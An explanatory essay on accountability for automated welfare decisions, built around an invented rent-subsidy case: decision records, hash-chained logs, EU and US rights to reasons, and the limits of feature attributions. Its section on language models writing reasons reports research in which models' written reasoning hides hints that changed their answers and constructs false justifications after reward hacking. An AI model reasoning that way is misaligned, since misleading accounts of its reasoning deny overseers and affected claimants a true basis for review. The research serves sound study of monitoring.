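During model building, the developer should record where the data came from, how it cleaned the data, which options it rejected and, most importantly, which proxy it chose. A developer that wants to detect false claims may have no reliable list of them, so it might train the model on claims that officers stopped in the past. The model would then learn to predict officers' past decisions, including their mistakes. An adviser who found this in the file could make a better argument from it than from any explanation of the 0.78.

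The developer should also record how it measured success. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of an American model that predicted reoffending. When the researchers looked only at defendants who had not gone on to reoffend, they found that the model had rated black defendants medium or high risk at over double the rate for white defendants. The model's developers replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. In practice a model cannot meet both standards of fairness, so an outsider needs to know which one the developer chose and who approved the choice.

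The decision-making stage covers procedures, staff training, the model's inputs and outputs, and what the officer saw on the screen and did. Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice tends to drift from the manual. The city's manual may require officers to read the whole tenancy file when, according to the logs, few open it. This stage also includes what followed, such as the letter to the claimant and the instruction to the payment system.

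Finally, the city should keep a record of investigations, including audits, repairs and what it disclosed to whom. If an ombudsman learned that an auditor had reported faulty income data two years earlier, they would want to know why the city was still using it.

Organisations don't have to store everything. Cobbe and colleagues say the information should be relevant to the forum, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible, and they warn that too much of it can obscure as much as too little. A city that sent the ombudsman four million lines of log files, for example, would explain almost nothing. Their paper proposes a framework, but they did not test whether organisations that follow it give better accounts of themselves.

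### What software can log and what a person has to write

Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, distinguish records about a system from records that come from it. Records about the system, such as the contract, the test results and the training manual, mostly describe how it ought to work. Logs come from the system and show what happened when people used it. The ombudsman needs the manual to learn how the officer was meant to interpret a score of 0.78, and the logs to check whether the officer followed the manual.

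Recording can also be passive or active. Software can passively log that the officer opened the claim at 10:41 and pressed "stop" at 10:43, but it cannot log why. Recording the reason is active, because somebody has to ask the officer for it and the officer has to write it down.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* observes that current approaches to logging focus on events such as inputs, outputs, timestamps, model versions and errors. It argues that such logs are inadequate for high-risk work because many serious failures arise from how people and systems work together, for instance when nobody is clear who should check what.

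When the officer writes the reason also matters. Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, argues that an explanation should record the reasoning as it occurred, and that a later summary is no substitute. An officer who writes the reason after a complaint arrives knows what the city needs them to say and may be tempted to say it. Writing the reason at the time of the decision removes that temptation, although it doesn't guarantee that the stated reason was the real one.

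### The legal minimum

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it both after it goes on the market and in use. These purposes concern the system's general behaviour, and none is specifically meant to help a person challenge a decision. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* interprets the article to mean that, in practice, engineers would log each use of the model and give every dataset a unique identifier, so that an investigator can trace an output back to the data behind it.

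Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, which identify people by features such as their faces. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input data that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 has no equivalent requirement to identify the officer who stopped the claimant's subsidy.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers (roughly, the developers) to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, so a city may have few logs to keep if the model runs on its supplier's computers. Six months is also short, because a claimant could easily spend that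 long in the city's internal complaints procedure before reaching an ombudsman.

Colorado's new law has more generous terms. From January 2027, developers must keep records for at least three years after creating them, and deployers must keep theirs for at least three years after the decision. Developers' records must include version identifiers, changelogs (lists of what changed between versions) and the notices of material updates they sent to deployers. Deployers' records "may include" similar items, but deployers only have to keep what is reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance. Three years can still run out before a case is decided. Pintarich's letter dated from December 2014, and the appeal judges did not rule on it until 2018, although an agency already in a dispute would normally keep its records.

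Neither set of retention rules expressly requires officers to record why they agreed with a score. Colorado's deployers must offer human review of some adverse decisions, so they would presumably need a record that the review took place, but a date and a signature might be enough. Other laws may require more, such as statutes that oblige officials to give reasons.

Records are also of little use if nobody can find them. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that the policies cover the relevant AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

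### A record for one claim

A useful record of the claimant's case can be short. Both the case and the record below are invented, and the record assumes that the model used someone else's income.

| Field | Entry | Who or what supplies it | What an outsider can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Scored 2 December 2026, 02:14; stopped 3 December, 10:43 | Software | Which rules and staff instructions applied on the day |
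| Data and source | Income of 2,400 a month, from the tax agency's November file, matched on name and date of birth | Software | Whether the facts were right, and whether they were hers |
| Model version | 3.2, installed 16 November 2026 | Software | How this version did in tests, and what had changed since the last one |
| Score | 0.78 | Software | Whether the same version gives the same score for the same data |
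| Threshold | 0.70, set by the head of benefits on 16 November | Manager | Who chose the cut-off, and whether another would have spared her |
| Officer | Staff number 417, acting under a written delegation | Software | Whether this person had the power to stop the claim |
| Evidence opened | Score screen at 10:41; no other document | Software | What the officer could have known |
| Grounds | "High score. Income over the limit." | Officer | Whether the law allows these grounds and the evidence supports them |
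| Notice sent | Letter posted 4 December, with the deadline for an appeal | Software | Whether she heard in time to challenge the decision |

An adviser could find the mistake in this record within minutes. Two people can share a name and date of birth, and the officer never opened the payslips that would have shown the income wasn't hers. If the city had stored only the score and the outcome, the adviser would have had to argue about the model's general reliability, which is far harder.

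Some fields record less than their names suggest. "Evidence opened" shows that a document was on the screen, but not that anybody read it. The field would also miss a phone call to the claimant or a paper letter, so the officer needs somewhere to note those.

The city should keep a shorter version of this record for the claims it did not flag. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes how an American employment regulator obtained a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup, whose hiring software had filtered out older applicants. The regulator could show this because it could compare the software's output across applicants. If the city deleted its records of the 9,000 unflagged claims, a tenants' union could not find out whether the model treated people with irregular earnings more harshly than everyone else.

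### How to show that nobody changed the record

The city keeps the records by which others will judge it, so it has a motive to alter them in its favor. For example, an officer might add a few documents to the "evidence opened" field after a complaint. A hash function can make such changes detectable. It turns any file into a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, the slightest change gives a different one, and with a good function nobody can feasibly construct a second file that matches. In a chained log, software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint. Seck's proposed system keeps such a log using SHA-256, a common hash function, and adds entries while it works on the case.

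In a toy version, you calculate each fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the number in the new entry and keeping the last two digits. Suppose the chain starts at 11 and the entries are the number of documents the officer opened for each of three claims in a row. The last column shows the fingerprints after somebody changes the claimant's entry from 0 to 3 and recalculates the rest.

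| Claim | Documents opened | Calculation | Fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 7 × 11 + 2 = 79 | 79 | 79 |
| The claimant's | 0 | 7 × 79 + 0 = 553 | 53 | 56 |
| Third | 4 | 7 × 53 + 4 = 375 | 75 | 96 |

If the forger changes the entry but not the fingerprints, the two no longer match. If the forger also recalculates all the fingerprints, the chain is consistent but ends in 96, and nobody outside the city would notice unless they already knew that it should end in 75. So the city should send its latest fingerprint to someone else every night, such as the ombudsman or a timestamping service that signs it with the date and time. The toy rule has only 100 possible fingerprints, so a forger could easily find other entries that make the chain end in 75, but this isn't feasible with SHA-256.

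An outside timestamp proves that an entry existed by a certain time, though not that the officer wrote it at the moment of the decision. An officer who made up the grounds for a December decision in January could not obtain a December timestamp for them.

A plain fingerprint can reveal a secret if there are few possible values. There are only 101 possible scores between 0.00 and 1.00, so a landlord with a score's fingerprint could calculate all 101 fingerprints and see which one matched. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) recommends a cryptographic commitment, which it compares to a sealed document in a safe place. The city could make one by hashing the file together with a secret random value. It would then publish the result, which reveals nothing about the contents, and keep the secret value as an "opening key".

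Suppose the city publishes a commitment to version 3.2 and its 0.70 threshold in a newspaper on 16 November. In February the claimant says that the city lowered the threshold from 0.80 after seeing her claim. The city gives the ombudsman the file and the opening key, and the ombudsman repeats the calculation. If the result matches the published commitment, the city had settled on 0.70 before it scored her.

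Kroll and colleagues add a proof that the city followed its rule. The city could make separate commitments to its rule, the claimant's data and the outcome. It could then publish a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the rule, applied to the data, gives that outcome, without revealing any of them. If it used the same commitment to the rule for all 10,000 claims, anyone could verify that it had applied one rule to everybody. Kroll and colleagues call this "procedural regularity", meaning that the decision-maker announced a set of rules and applied them consistently. In the claimant's case, though, the proof would cover only the flag. The officer's decision to stop the money was not a calculation, so the city could commit to what the officer wrote but could not prove that it followed from any rule or data.

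Kroll and colleagues are clear that a consistently applied rule may still be a bad one. A model that treated every cleaner with irregular hours as a suspect would pass all these tests. A commitment also doesn't guarantee that an entry is true. If the tax agency sent the wrong person's income, the city would have sealed the wrong figure. Nor can the methods reveal an event that nobody logged.

The city could also refuse to hand over the key, or say it had lost it. The ombudsman would know that something was wrong, but not what. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the oversight body could assume the missing file contained damaging evidence, much as American courts may when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence.

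*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* combines similar tools into a record-keeping system that prevents back-dating and lets the public audit records without reading them. Kroll and colleagues accept that their methods can be inefficient for some applications, and a housing department probably doesn't need the most elaborate ones. Keeping a chained log and sending its fingerprint to the ombudsman every night would be cheap and would help expose records quietly edited after a complaint, which seems the most likely kind of tampering.

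### When nobody can run the decision again

The easiest way to check a score is to run the same data through the same version of the model and see whether the result is 0.78 again. This works if the model is fixed and the city has kept both the data and that version. Random choices make this check harder. If the city's software also picks some unflagged claims at random for a spot check, the city should generate all the random choices from one recorded starting number, called a seed. Kroll and colleagues explain that anybody with the seed can then replay the selection exactly. But the city could try seeds until it found one it liked, so part of the seed should come from a source the city doesn't control.

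Some models update themselves after every decision, so the code and the original data are not enough to reproduce an old result. Kroll and colleagues propose designing the system so that everything that affects the outcome is a recorded input.

The output of a language model is even harder to reproduce. Suppose the city adds one to summarise each claimant's file, and the officer reads the summary instead of the payslips. The model normally picks its words partly at random, so a second run may produce a different summary. Seck's system uses the least random setting when it sorts cases into categories. This helps, but small differences in how the supplier's computers process a request can still change the wording. The supplier may also have replaced the model by the time the claimant complains, and then nobody can run the old one.

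The city should therefore store the summary exactly as the officer saw it, along with the instructions and documents it gave the model, the settings, the date and the supplier's name for the model version. A reviewer can then compare the summary with the payslips and see what it left out without running the model again. If the old version is still available, the reviewer could also run it 20 times. If 17 of the summaries left out the payslips, the fault would almost certainly affect other claimants too. The reruns would show how the model tends to behave, but the stored summary would still be the only evidence of what the officer read about this claimant.

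The old version is also needed for retesting a case. Stewart proposes letting affected people resubmit their case with changed inputs to see whether the outcome changes. The claimant could, for example, replace the wrong income with her own and see whether her score fell below 0.70. She can do this only while version 3.2 still runs, so the city's contract should require the supplier to keep each version working until the time for appeals has passed.

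Colorado's law would not help much here. It requires developers to tell deployers about material updates, but the records it lists do not include a working copy of the old version. It also excludes tools that an individual uses solely to summarise or present information for human review. The city could argue that its summariser is one of these, although a summary that leaves out a payslip can lead to somebody losing their home, just as a score can.

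### What recording does to staff and claimants

Chappidi and colleagues used Prolific, an online platform for research participants, to recruit 100 professionals with software experience who worked with or managed algorithmic systems. The participants came from 21 countries, and most had no more than five years' experience. Of their organisations, 87 per cent recorded information about their systems automatically, and 47 per cent also kept some records by hand. The organisations kept these records mainly for their own purposes. While 74 per cent used them to monitor or improve the system's performance, only 31 per cent mentioned legal or regulatory compliance.

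Fifty-eight respondents said that recording changed how organisations worked, and 50 of them thought the changes were good. Twenty-two said that employees behaved differently afterwards, and some described colleagues who took more care over documentation. But 23 said that staff had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. Some described employees who became less active or even depressed, and one spoke of an "Orwellian feeling". Another had seen people change records in bulk to meet their performance targets and then change them back after the audit. A chained log would have exposed those edits, but not false information entered from the start.

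This resistance is easier to understand given that 47 per cent of respondents said their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance. An officer who knows that a manager counts the documents opened per claim can open each one for a second and paste in a stock reason, leaving the ombudsman with a record that looks better but is less informative.

The survey relied on what people said about their own workplaces, and its participants had backgrounds in software, so its findings may not apply well to benefits officers. It can't show how common evasion is, or whether the records ever helped an outsider. Only 11 per cent of respondents reported that anyone outside their organisation had queried or challenged its records.

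Fuller records also put claimants at risk, because a leak could expose the incomes of 10,000 households. Under data protection law, organisations should generally collect only what they need, use it for a stated purpose and delete it afterwards. Chappidi and colleagues warn that an organisation may instead "cast the net wide" and decide later what was worth keeping. Only 18 per cent of their respondents worried that somebody might reuse their records for another purpose.

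The best numbers on the other side come from Stewart's analysis of 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025. In the cases that had finished, challengers with at least partial access to the evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and those with none succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart cautions that the gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach a court or regulator, and does not claim that access causes success. The way Stewart coded the cases may also widen the gap. Stewart classified them alone, and in borderline cases counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. People with strong cases are more likely to be able to do that anyway. Six challengers to online platforms had full access and still lost, because an American law, Section 230, shielded the platforms from liability.

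So the figures don't show that better records would have won the lost cases. But the claimant's case still supports keeping the "data and source" field, because without it she might never learn that the income belonged to somebody else. The drawbacks in the survey come largely from what organisations do with records, so the city can limit them while keeping all nine fields. It could keep the records for as long as she can still bring a challenge, delete finer details such as the seconds spent on each page much sooner, and forbid managers to use any of the data to rank their staff.

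## What reasons is the person owed, and can they be trusted?

Unless the claimant or someone acting for her asks for the decision record, she sees only the letter that the city posted on 4 December. If the letter reads "We have assessed your claim as high risk and stopped your subsidy", she learns that the money has stopped but very little about why. She cannot tell whether the city has the wrong facts about her, is applying a rule she could dispute, or is right.

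The city could instead have written that the tax agency's file shows an income of 2,400 a month, that she declared 1,500, and that the limit is 2,000. She would see at once that the 2,400 wasn't hers. If it had been, she could still argue that the city should average irregular earnings over a year, or accept that she had no case and look for a cheaper flat. A statement of reasons, the explanation an organisation gives to the person affected, should let her understand the decision, correct the facts, challenge the rule and judge whether an appeal is worth the trouble.

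### Explaining a score and justifying a decision

An explanation, in the narrow sense, describes what produced an output, while a justification shows why the decision was right under the rule that governs it. Often, what produced the output does not justify the decision. The city's model may raise a score when somebody has recently moved, perhaps because officers in the past stopped many claims from people who had just moved. That would explain part of the claimant's score of 0.78, but it would not justify stopping her subsidy, because moving house is not a ground for doing so. But if her income was over the limit, the city could justify stopping the money even if it had picked her claim at random.

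The officer's note in the record, "High score. Income over the limit", gives two kinds of reason. The score explains why the officer opened the file, and the income is a legal ground for the decision. The claim about income is either true or false, and an ombudsman can ask for the evidence. If the letter to the claimant mentions only the score, she can dispute only the workings of a model she can't see.

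### One score and several true explanations

Suppose the model calculates its score by adding four numbers. Every claim starts at 0.30. The claimant gets another 0.15 for a recent change of address, 0.08 for a missing document, and 0.25 for an unreported change in income, because the tax agency's figure is higher than hers.

| Part of the score | Amount | Score without it | Flagged at 0.70? |
|---|---|---|---|
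| Starting score | 0.30 | – | – |
| Unreported income change | 0.25 | 0.53 | No |
| Recent address change | 0.15 | 0.63 | No |
| Missing document | 0.08 | 0.70 | Yes |

The city could tell her that the income change contributed most to her score, or that the missing document raised it. It could also tell her that the model would not have flagged her if she had stayed at her old address, or if the threshold had been 0.80. All four statements are true, but they would lead her to do different things. If she hears only about the document, she may spend a week finding it, even though the model would still have flagged her with the document on file, because her score would have been exactly 0.70.

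None of these statements shows her that the income belongs to somebody else. The calculation uses the 2,400 without checking it. Another claimant who had earned that much and hidden it, and who had also moved and left out a document, would get the same score and explanation. To find the mistake, somebody has to compare the figure with her payslips, which were not part of the model's input.

The amounts in the table are a feature attribution, which divides the score among the inputs. The statement about her old address is a counterfactual, which describes a change that would have led to a different result. Counterfactuals are popular partly because an organisation can give them without revealing how its model works. But a decision usually has several possible counterfactuals, and the shortest may be useless to the person who receives it, as it is here because the claimant can't undo her move.

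*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes transparent models, which a person can follow, from models that need a separate technique to explain their outputs. The four-number model is transparent, since anyone can do the sum. For more complicated models, developers often use SHAP, which is based on an idea from game theory. It adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the score. LIME instead makes many slightly altered copies of a claim, scores them all, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Its explanation depends on how much the copies differ from the original.

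These techniques can disagree even when each one's calculation is correct. Suppose a second model adds more to the score for a missing document when there is also an unreported income change. The missing document adds 0.04 by itself but 0.12 alongside the income change. The income change adds 0.21 by itself, so together they add 0.33. With the starting score and the address change, the claimant again gets 0.78.

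In the second model, the document adds 0.04 in the half of the possible orders where it comes before the income change, and 0.12 in the half where it comes after, for an average of 0.08. The income change adds 0.21 or 0.29, for an average of 0.25. Both averages match those in the first model, so SHAP gives the two models identical attributions. But if the claimant had supplied the document, the second model would have scored her at 0.66 and not flagged her, while the first would still have flagged her. A technique that removes one input and measures the drop would give the document 0.12 in the second model, whereas SHAP would give it 0.08. An adviser who saw only one of these figures would not know that the other existed.

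Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 said they ran into disagreements between explanations in their daily work. There was no agreed way of settling them. An organisation with several explanations can choose the one that suits it, and the affected person would find it hard to prove that it had done so.

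Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). It covers techniques, including SHAP, whose attributions add up to the score and whose attributions for a sum of two models equal the sum of each model's attributions. For reasonably flexible models, such a technique can do no better than random guessing at some simple questions about how changing an input would affect the output. It is better to ask the exact question one cares about and answer it by rerunning the model with changed inputs, as Stewart proposes.

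Even a perfect explanation of the model would not show whether the city's decision was wrong, because that depends on her payslips and the subsidy rules. Attributions are more useful to an auditor reviewing thousands of claims. If a change of address contributes heavily to scores across a district, the auditor has reason to ask the developer why, even if the individual figures are inexact.

### When the explanation blames the claimant

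Lima and colleagues argue that explanations can make accountability worse. They draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, for whom blaming somebody is a response to the reasons that person acted on. When a system appears to give reasons for what it did, people may start to treat it as something that can deserve blame. They may then focus less on the developer who built the system and the deployer who decided to use it.

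Their second argument is that others may hold the person who receives an explanation partly responsible for the result, because someone who knows which inputs mattered seems to have had some control over it. If the city writes "The system flagged your claim because you did not provide a document", it sounds as if the claimant brought this on herself. But in the first model, the document made no difference to whether the system flagged her, and in the second, it mattered so much only because the city had attached a stranger's income to her claim. The sentence describes one input fairly but misleads readers about who was at fault. Lima and colleagues worry that developers could deliberately shift blame this way, using both the algorithm and the people it affects as scapegoats.

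Their argument is mostly conceptual. They cite experiments in which people blamed AI systems for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges, but they do not claim that explanations alone increase blame. They want developers to build models that people can understand in the first place, and they want regulation that developers cannot escape by publishing explanations. More simply, a deployer can use its letters to describe its own actions ("we used the tax agency's figure") before it describes anything the claimant did or failed to do.

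### What European law entitles her to

The leading European case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone operator had refused a customer known as CK a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated that her credit was very good. An Austrian court held in 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that ruling, refused to do so because it considered that the company had met its obligations, although the company had told CK nothing more.

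CK went back to court, and the judge appointed an expert to work out what she needed. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the scores the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Those scores would let her check whether the company was telling the truth, but they involved other people's data. The Austrian court asked the CJEU how much of the list she was entitled to under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

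The judges held that it gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. CK had to be able to understand which of her data the company had used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. But the company could not use complexity as an excuse for explaining nothing. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For the rent-subsidy claimant, that would mean something like the third column of the table. The company also had to explain the difference between the score it sent CK and the assessment that lost her the contract.

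The word "actually" matters because it rules out a plausible story that somebody puts together afterwards. The judges reasoned that people need the explanation to use their rights under Article 22. These rights let them give their point of view and contest a solely automated decision, and they can hardly do either without understanding the reasons for it.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets excused it from saying more. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a general exemption for trade secrets, including one in Austrian law. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides case by case how much the affected person may see. The company can no longer decide for itself whether the formula is a secret, though CK might still never see it.

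This right to an explanation covers only solely automated decisions, which under the SCHUFA ruling include scores that play a determining role. If the housing officer did a real assessment, the claimant probably can't use it. She can still ask for a copy of her data, and the GDPR also entitles her to whatever the city knows about where the data came from. The judges in CK's case pointed out that people use this separate right of access to check the accuracy of their data. In the invented case, the copy would be more useful to her than the explanation because it would contain the 2,400.

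Article 86 of the EU AI Act is aimed more directly at people in her position. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives a person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a listed high-risk system and has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. An officer's involvement does not by itself rule out the right. But a recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* refers to decisions "based mainly upon" the output, so the city could argue that its officer relied mainly on other evidence. The article also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

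Deployers have little guidance on what to write. A manual for the Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs (2025) notes that Article 86 contains no detailed instructions for complying with it. "The main elements of the decision" could mean the income figure and the limit, which would help the claimant, or a sentence about risk indicators.

It is unclear whether people can use the right to an explanation yet. The AI Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 still stands, and recital 40 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the EU postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since August. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that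 they start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. A claimant could argue that the list already exists and Article 86 refers to it. The city could answer that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

If the city wins that argument, it has another. According to the amending text on EUR-Lex, the Act will apply to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if the systems' designs change significantly after it, but public authorities must bring their older systems into line by 2 August 2030. Version 3.2 of the city's model went live in November 2026, so on the reading least generous to the claimant, she might wait more than three and a half years for an explanation of the decision that left her unable to pay this month's rent. The first reading seems better suited to the purpose of Article 86, but no court had settled the point by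 December 2026.

### What American law entitles her to

Colorado's SB 26-189 requires deployers to send a notice within 30 days of an adverse decision that automated technology materially influenced. The notice must describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language, and explain how to correct personal data and ask for human review. It must also offer a simple way to request more information, including the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of the personal data.

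The statute does not expressly require the deployer to state the principal reasons for the decision. It mentions the "principal factors" behind an output only when describing what a human reviewer must be able to understand. A landlord might therefore tell a rejected tenant that a screening tool's score influenced the decision, without saying what lowered the score. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules clarifying these notices and could require more detail.

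The Colorado law lets people correct inaccurate data but not predictions or scores. A person who can replace the 2,400 with her real income has still removed the basis for the score, but the deployer need not recalculate it just because the data has changed, so she would also have to ask for reconsideration. A deployer can withhold trade secrets as long as it tells her that it has withheld something. Unlike in the EU, it does not have to give them to a court or regulator first. It also need not give explanations that would compromise legally required fraud-prevention programmes.

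American credit applicants have had a more specific right since the 1970s. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, and its implementing rule, Regulation B, requires the specific, principal reasons. A lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. It normally has to give the reasons, or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them, within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report, and gives the applicant the right to dispute mistakes in it.

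The official commentary on Regulation B states that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and it allows a lender to list "length of residence" without saying whether the period was too short. It also lets lenders choose the reasons from a scoring system in more than one way. For instance, a lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who just passed or for all applicants. The two comparisons can produce different lists, so disagreement between explanation techniques has existed in credit law for decades, since long before SHAP.

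In a 2022 circular, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders must meet this duty even if their algorithms are too complex to explain. The duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it would remain if the Bureau withdrew that guidance. Colorado's new law builds on the federal notices and does not require lenders to send a second notice if the federal one also meets the state's requirements.

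The table applies the four sets of rules to the claimant, as if each one's territory included her city.

| Law | Could it expose the wrong income? | Could she use it for a decision on 3 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Yes, if she asks for a copy of her data | Yes for the data; the explanation depends on the officer's role |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, if the city treats her income as a main element | Disputed |
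| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Yes, if she follows the instructions for requesting her data | No, it covers decisions from 1 January 2027 |
| US credit notices | Perhaps, if "income" is among the reasons | No, a rent subsidy is not credit |

Only the credit notice must give reasons without her asking, or at least tell her that she can ask for them. With the other three, she would have to know, or work out from instructions, that her data was worth requesting. The city could make that request unnecessary by including the income figure, its source and the limit in the first letter.

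### When a language model writes the reasons

A city with a thousand letters to send might ask a language model to draft them. The model did not calculate the 0.78 score, and if it is given only that score and the file, it will produce fluent reasons that may have nothing to do with the calculation. The city can fix this fairly easily by supplying the figures from the decision record and having software check that every number in the letter matches one of them.

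Knowing what to do is harder when a language model recommends whether to stop the subsidy and gives its own reasons. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It looks like a record of how the model reached its conclusion. Researchers call it "faithful" if it includes whatever led the model to its answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, reports a test of whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. The researchers gave two models multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with one. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, and another was an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.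 On average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. So in roughly three out of four cases, someone reading Claude's reasoning would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that changed it.

The researchers also trained a model on tasks that rewarded it for choosing a wrong answer whenever a hint pointed to one. The model learned to exploit the hints in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the six set-ups it mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. Instead it often constructed an argument for the wrong answer. A benefits department that trained a model to agree with its officers' past decisions might likewise get one that repeated whatever pattern the officers had followed and gave respectable reasons for it.

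Iván Arcuschin and colleagues avoided planted hints, which could be criticised as artificial, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models, for example, whether one river is longer than another and then, separately, the reverse. Some models systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, and wrote a sensible-looking argument each time. This happened with 13 per cent of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The same Claude model did poorly in the experiment with planted hints, which suggests that the rate of unfaithful reasoning depends heavily on the kind of influence being tested. All these models are now well behind the best ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a city would buy in December 2026.

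In August 2025, the evaluation group METR reported a more encouraging result from repeating the hint experiments with clues too complicated for a model to use without working through them in writing. The written reasoning almost always showed that the model had used them. This helps anyone monitoring a model for an elaborate plan, but it is less reassuring for the claimant, because a model can apply a prejudice against people from a certain street or with a certain surname without working through anything in writing.

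The city can run its own version of Chen's experiment before it relies on a model's reasons. It might take 200 old claims and run each one through the model twice, once with a note that a previous officer suspected fraud and once without. If the recommendation changes in 40 claims and the stated reasons mention the note in only 10 of them, the other 30 letters would have left out a factor that changed the recommendation. The city should repeat the test with surnames, nationalities and addresses, and show the results to the ombudsman, who could not detect the problem from the letters alone because each one would look reasonable.

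### Whether human reasons are any better

People also make up reasons afterwards. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were in fact identical. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. Similarly, a housing officer who stops a claim because they are having a bad morning, or because a score of 0.78 looks alarming in red, may sincerely give "income over the limit" as the reason.

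So it would be unfair to hold language models to a standard of faithfulness that no official could meet, but the comparison does not help the city much. Law has long treated officials' reasons with suspicion. American courts, for example, generally judge an agency's decision on the grounds it gave at the time, not on better ones its lawyers thought of later. This commits the agency to grounds that a court can test, though it doesn't prove that those grounds were what moved the official. If the officer's stated ground is income, the claimant can answer with payslips, whatever the officer was really thinking.

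This works for mistakes of fact but poorly for hidden discrimination, where the stated ground may be valid and the real one unlawful. Hidden discrimination is easier to test for in an AI system than in an officer. Nobody can rerun the officer's decision of 3 December with a different surname on the file, but the city can do this with a model, several hundred times if necessary, as long as it has kept the old version.

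*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) bases a proposal for American agencies partly on this kind of possibility. Caputo argues that government needs expertise to deal with complicated problems, but that courts, legislators and the public then struggle to understand what it is doing. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted while deliberating on a technical case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Courts have coped by checking procedures and paperwork, which has made the paperwork enormous. Changing the number in one air-quality limit took regulators three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble.

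Caputo's aim is "scrutability", meaning that outsiders can understand the reasons, evidence and assumptions behind a decision and identify who is responsible for it. Caputo proposes three measures. An agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" on the purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions of each AI system it used, which would become part of the record that courts review. A "material-model-change trigger" would define which updates amount to a change in the rule the system applies, and the agency would have to go through a proper procedure before making them. If the city retrained its model and a change of address then counted twice as much, it could not treat the update as maintenance. Under "deference to audit", courts would give weight to an agency's use of AI if the agency had audited it against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, and would no longer defer simply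 because the agency was expert.

Courts and the public could also use AI to search large records and test the assumptions in them. Caputo thinks existing technology could support the basic arrangement, with testing and legal safeguards for each field. Caputo also speculates that researchers might one day verify a model's reasoning directly, which is impossible with human officials. The experiments on chains of thought are a good reason to treat that idea as speculative for now.

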